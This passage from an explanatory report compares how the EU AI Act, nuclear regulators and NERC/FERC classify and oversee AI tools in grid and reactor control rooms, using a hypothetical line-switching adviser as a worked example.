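How regulators treat the AI depends largely on how the provider describes its purpose. The AI is meant to lower the voltage, and high voltage can damage equipment, so the provider could say that the tool protects property, or it could call the same tool "voltage optimisation". The distinction matters because high voltage can also cause blackouts. On 28 April 2025, rising voltages disconnected one generator after another in Spain, and most of Spain and Portugal lost power.

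The test based on consequences is equally debatable. A vendor could say a bad recommendation does no harm unless the operator accepts it, the company's conventional software fails to reveal the danger in time, and another line fails. The European Commission does tell companies to take into account backup systems that could prevent the harm. A critic could reply that a tool that steers operators towards an insecure network endangers people even if other safeguards usually work.

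The adviser would probably not be high-risk under the draft, since the Commission repeatedly excludes tools that only inform or recommend. It resembles the outage warning, which is not high-risk, in that a person decides what to do. The Commission's examples still leave some doubt, because the adviser also supports decisions about grid stability, as the high-risk anomaly detector does. An AI that opened the line itself would be much harder to exclude. The vendor couldn't avoid a high-risk classification by selling the forecasting, recommending and switching parts as separate modules, because the Commission would treat parts that work together for a high-risk purpose as one system.

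If the adviser fell within the entry, the provider could still claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory work, but it would have to document its reasons and register the system. The claim looks weak because choosing which line to open is the main part of the decision.

As a high-risk system in the EU, the adviser would face checks that it would not face in the United States. The provider should discover in testing that the AI ignores the next failure, and either fix this or warn about it in the instructions. If the operator accepted the recommendation and no other line failed, nobody would have to report the near miss, but an authority investigating the tool could ask for its logs.

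If the adviser is not high-risk, the 2017 regulation still requires the grid company to prepare for the loss of another line. The AI Act would add little beyond a general duty to support the company's staff in understanding AI, with no particular level of knowledge required.

### The three approaches compared

| | Nuclear regulators (US, Canada, UK) | NERC and FERC | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The NRC, CNSC and ONR, each under its own country's law | NERC writes standards; FERC approves them | EU lawmakers wrote the AI Act; national authorities enforce the duties for grid AI |
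| Binding force | Licences and regulations bind; the joint AI principles do not | Standards bind, but none is specific to control room AI | The Act binds; the Commission's guidelines do not |
| Trigger for review | In the US, a change that needs a licence amendment | None for an advisory tool; a reliability coordinator reviews some automatic schemes | High-risk status, which requires the provider to assess its own system |
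| Treatment of autonomy | Five NRC levels and a joint four-region model, with no requirements attached | No classification | Oversight of high-risk AI must suit its autonomy; no defined levels |
| The human's role | At today's US plants, licensed operators must be at the controls | Certified operators make the decisions; no minimum crew | Trained people must be able to override or stop high-risk AI |
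| Key dates | NRC plan ends in September 2027, with no date for guidance | None for control room AI | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| State in December 2026 | Principles, a mock review and UK sandboxes; no NRC guidance on reviewing AI | No standard on control room AI adopted or, apparently, proposed | Duties not yet in force; guidelines in draft and most standards unfinished |

Much of the difference between the nuclear and grid rules comes from the difference in hazard. A serious reactor accident does far more lasting harm than a blackout, so it's reasonable to require nuclear operators to get permission before changing certain equipment.

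The EU and the United States treat grid AI differently mostly because of their legal mandates, since the physical risks are much the same. Congress made grid reliability NERC's job, so NERC specifies how the grid must perform and leaves companies to choose their tools. The EU based the AI Act largely on its power to harmonise the single market, and the Act treats AI much like any other product that companies sell across borders. It can therefore place duties on vendors, whom NERC normally can't regulate. The same division of powers leaves the reactor under nuclear law.

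The number of regulated sites also limits what each regulatory system can do. The NRC oversees roughly 100 power reactors and can examine a proposal for one plant in detail. NERC oversees too many companies to do that. The AI Act covers 27 countries and far more companies than either regulator oversees, so authorities could not practically approve every high-risk AI system in advance. Self-assessment lets a vendor do most of the work once for all its customers.

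The drawback is that nobody outside the two companies has to check whether the AI suits a particular network. A model trained on short, heavily loaded lines around German cities might give poor advice about long, lightly loaded ones in northern Sweden. The Act requires the data to reflect the setting in which a high-risk system will be used, but the provider decides whether it does, so the Swedish operators may be the first to discover a mistake.
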